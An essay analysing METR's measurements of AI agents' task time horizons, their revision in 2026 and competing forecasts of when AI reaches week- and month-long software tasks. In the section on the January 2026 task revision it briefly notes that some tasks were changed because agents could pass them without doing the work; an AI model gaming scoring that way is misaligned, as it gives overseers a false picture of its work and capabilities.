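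The result comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published for METR on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models with a time horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR added tasks that it thinks would take people far longer than its earlier ones. It mostly estimated those times instead of having people do the tasks, so "about a week" is a rough figure.

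### The horizons METR measured

The table gives 50% time horizons in hours, with confidence intervals in brackets. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, so some models have two estimates. The last two columns start from 59 minutes in late February 2025.

| Model | Date | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
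| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 5.3 (2.8–12) | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 (5.3–66) | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | not measured | about 40, with newer tasks | 7.7 | 36 |

Every model beat the seven-month pace. On the original tasks, this could be measurement error, because all three confidence intervals include the seven-month figure. On the revised tasks, the seven-month figure is below the interval for all four models, though by only four minutes for o3. Every interval in the table includes the four-month figure. The models took mostly the same tests, so a quirk in METR's choice of tasks could have lengthened all the later horizons.

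From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about twelvefold in less than a year, doubling every 3.2 months. It then took up to nine and a half months to grow from 12 hours to 40, or about five and a half months per doubling. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because GPT-6 Astra came out some time before METR's report, METR had changed the tasks, and the 12-hour figure could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours.

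METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. It lowered this to 12 hours after correcting, on 3 March 2026, its use of regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise in the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The other figures on the revised tasks predate the correction, so the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too long as well. By March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra was putting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours.

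### What changed in the January 2026 tasks

METR called the revision Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or agents could pass without doing the work. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

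The recent trend also became steeper. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which can happen because METR has no fixed rule for choosing tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

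METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 minutes with the new. The difference in its scores wasn't statistically significant, which shows how much a horizon can change between two runs of the same test.

### Why the older tasks couldn't show a week-long horizon

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less and that the group needed much longer ones. Without longer tasks, a strong model passes nearly everything, and its estimated 50% horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success rate.

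The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the problem. METR put its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. On the curve through those two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of only 1.44, compared with 2 to 2.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on which published horizons one uses. This very flat curve gives the following predictions:

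| Human time for the task | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |
| 167 hours | 22% |

METR had hardly any evidence for the last two rows. The 22% chance of completing a month's work, which would be remarkable in a model released in February 2026, comes from extending a curve well past the tasks METR had tested.

A flat curve also makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in the scores. Raising the success rate around the halfway point from 50% to 55% would lengthen Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by 16–22%. The same increase would lengthen Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about 46%, from 14.5 hours to 21. The top of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was 66 hours, so METR couldn't rule out that it already had a week-long horizon.

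On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By early September it had added no other model. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had been released but had no published time horizon. The chart therefore has very little data for the months in which AI approached week-long tasks, and the claim that AI reached that length depends on the new tasks.

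The flat curve also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 14 times shorter. Starting from the 15 or 20 minutes that different sources give for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon had doubled every five and a half to seven months. That is close to the historical pace, while the 50% horizon grew much faster in the same year. Anyone who needs work to be right four times out of five had therefore seen much less acceleration, though part of the difference may be an artefact of fitting one curve to easy and hard tasks together.

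### How fast has the horizon been doubling?

In August 2025 the evidence for a faster trend was still modest. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had seen fairly good arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by that month, because developers were greatly increasing the training that rewards models for completing tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and judged that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

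Forecasters who adjusted for this still guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the recent acceleration was real. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it is around the top of her range.

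*METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay written after the January revision, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up so much of developers' computing budgets that they could no longer multiply it as cheaply. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was again 3.6 months, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was already far above the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid. Testing their two-technology version, which flattens after July 2026, will take more than a few months of later data.

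Some of the speed-up may come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 revised tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 minutes and 30 minutes. A model that gets good at two-minute tasks is therefore soon good at half-hour ones, so its horizon rises quickly. Difficulty rises much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

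This helps explain the very short doubling times for 2024, when the best horizon was crossing the easy stretch. It doesn't explain the growth since February 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 minutes.

Errors in the human timings don't seem to explain it either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, allowed for the small number of people timed on each task and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two people would make them too long or too short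 by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

METR also used non-public evidence to look for acceleration inside a laboratory, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

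If that's right, AI began to speed up AI research at about the point Kwa and colleagues had expected, when horizons reached tens of hours. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The time horizons don't clearly show the same acceleration, because the doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) in November 2026 is no shorter than the 89 days METR had already found for the period since 2024.

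### Longer tasks that are hard to check

The November update included some tasks that a computer can't score. In one, METR asked models to design an evaluation that its own researchers could use, and staff judged none of the results good enough. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that METR has too few such tasks to project a trend.

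Data from inside AI companies point to much shorter horizons on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their models perform on tasks from their own staff. At 80% success, he gets a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. From the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, he estimates that their horizons on METR's tasks would be 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

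Naam also says the gap is widening, and gives ratios of 133 and 177 for the best models of September 2026. These are less convincing because they rely on an assumed 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, not one that METR measured. In METR's earlier results, the 80% horizon was 4 to 14 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that still held in November, and the 50% horizon was about 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be between 3 and 10 hours, and the gap would be closer to Naam's lower ratios.

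Even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the recent pace or three years at the historical one. It would take longer to close if ability at everyday work is growing more slowly, as Naam finds it did at OpenAI between June and October. In all such comparisons, staff may give AI some tasks that are impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured horizon.

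### Which of the dates now look wrong?

The seven-month date for week-long tasks, April 2028, looks too late. It would still look too late if METR's new horizons were 2.3 times too long, the error ErnestScribbler considered. GPT-6 Astra's horizon would then be about 17 hours, and AI would reach 40 hours by the end of March 2027 at the recent pace or in August 2027 at the historical one. This applies only to 50% success on well-defined software tasks. For 80% success, the seven-month date was June 2029, and there is much less evidence that this is too late.

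Month-long tasks are about two doublings beyond week-long ones. These dates start from a 40-hour horizon on 20 November 2026:

| Target, at 50% success | Forecast from early 2025, doubling every 7 months | From November 2026, doubling every 7 months | From November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | June 2029 | February 2028 | July 2027 |
| One working year | July 2031 | March 2030 | July 2028 |

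In his comment on Ho's essay, Wildeford gave 2030 as his date for month-long software tasks. If he meant 50% success, that looks about two years too late, even if growth immediately slows to its old pace. The date could still be close if he meant 80% success. The 80% horizon is 4 to 14 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so if it doubles every seven months, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks between spring 2029 and spring 2030. At the recent pace, it would get there in 2028.

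His short-range forecast was more accurate. In autumn 2025 he predicted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have a horizon of two to four hours. METR measured 122 minutes, which was barely inside his range and almost exactly what seven-month doublings from February would give. METR's second run on the same tasks gave 164 minutes, further inside his range. At that point there was still little reason to abandon the historical pace. The models that broke from it most clearly, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out over the following five months.

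That autumn Wildeford also said that AGI would not come in 2027, a firmer view than the probability of just under 10% he had given in June. It is too early to score that claim or his median of 2030, but the recent software trend is evidence against them. If a 50% horizon of two working months counts as AGI, the seven-month trend put its arrival at the start of 2030, while extending the recent trend puts it in October 2027. But Wildeford had argued from the start that AI would progress faster in software than in other work because computers can check software, and METR's judgement tasks and the companies' internal figures both fit that argument.
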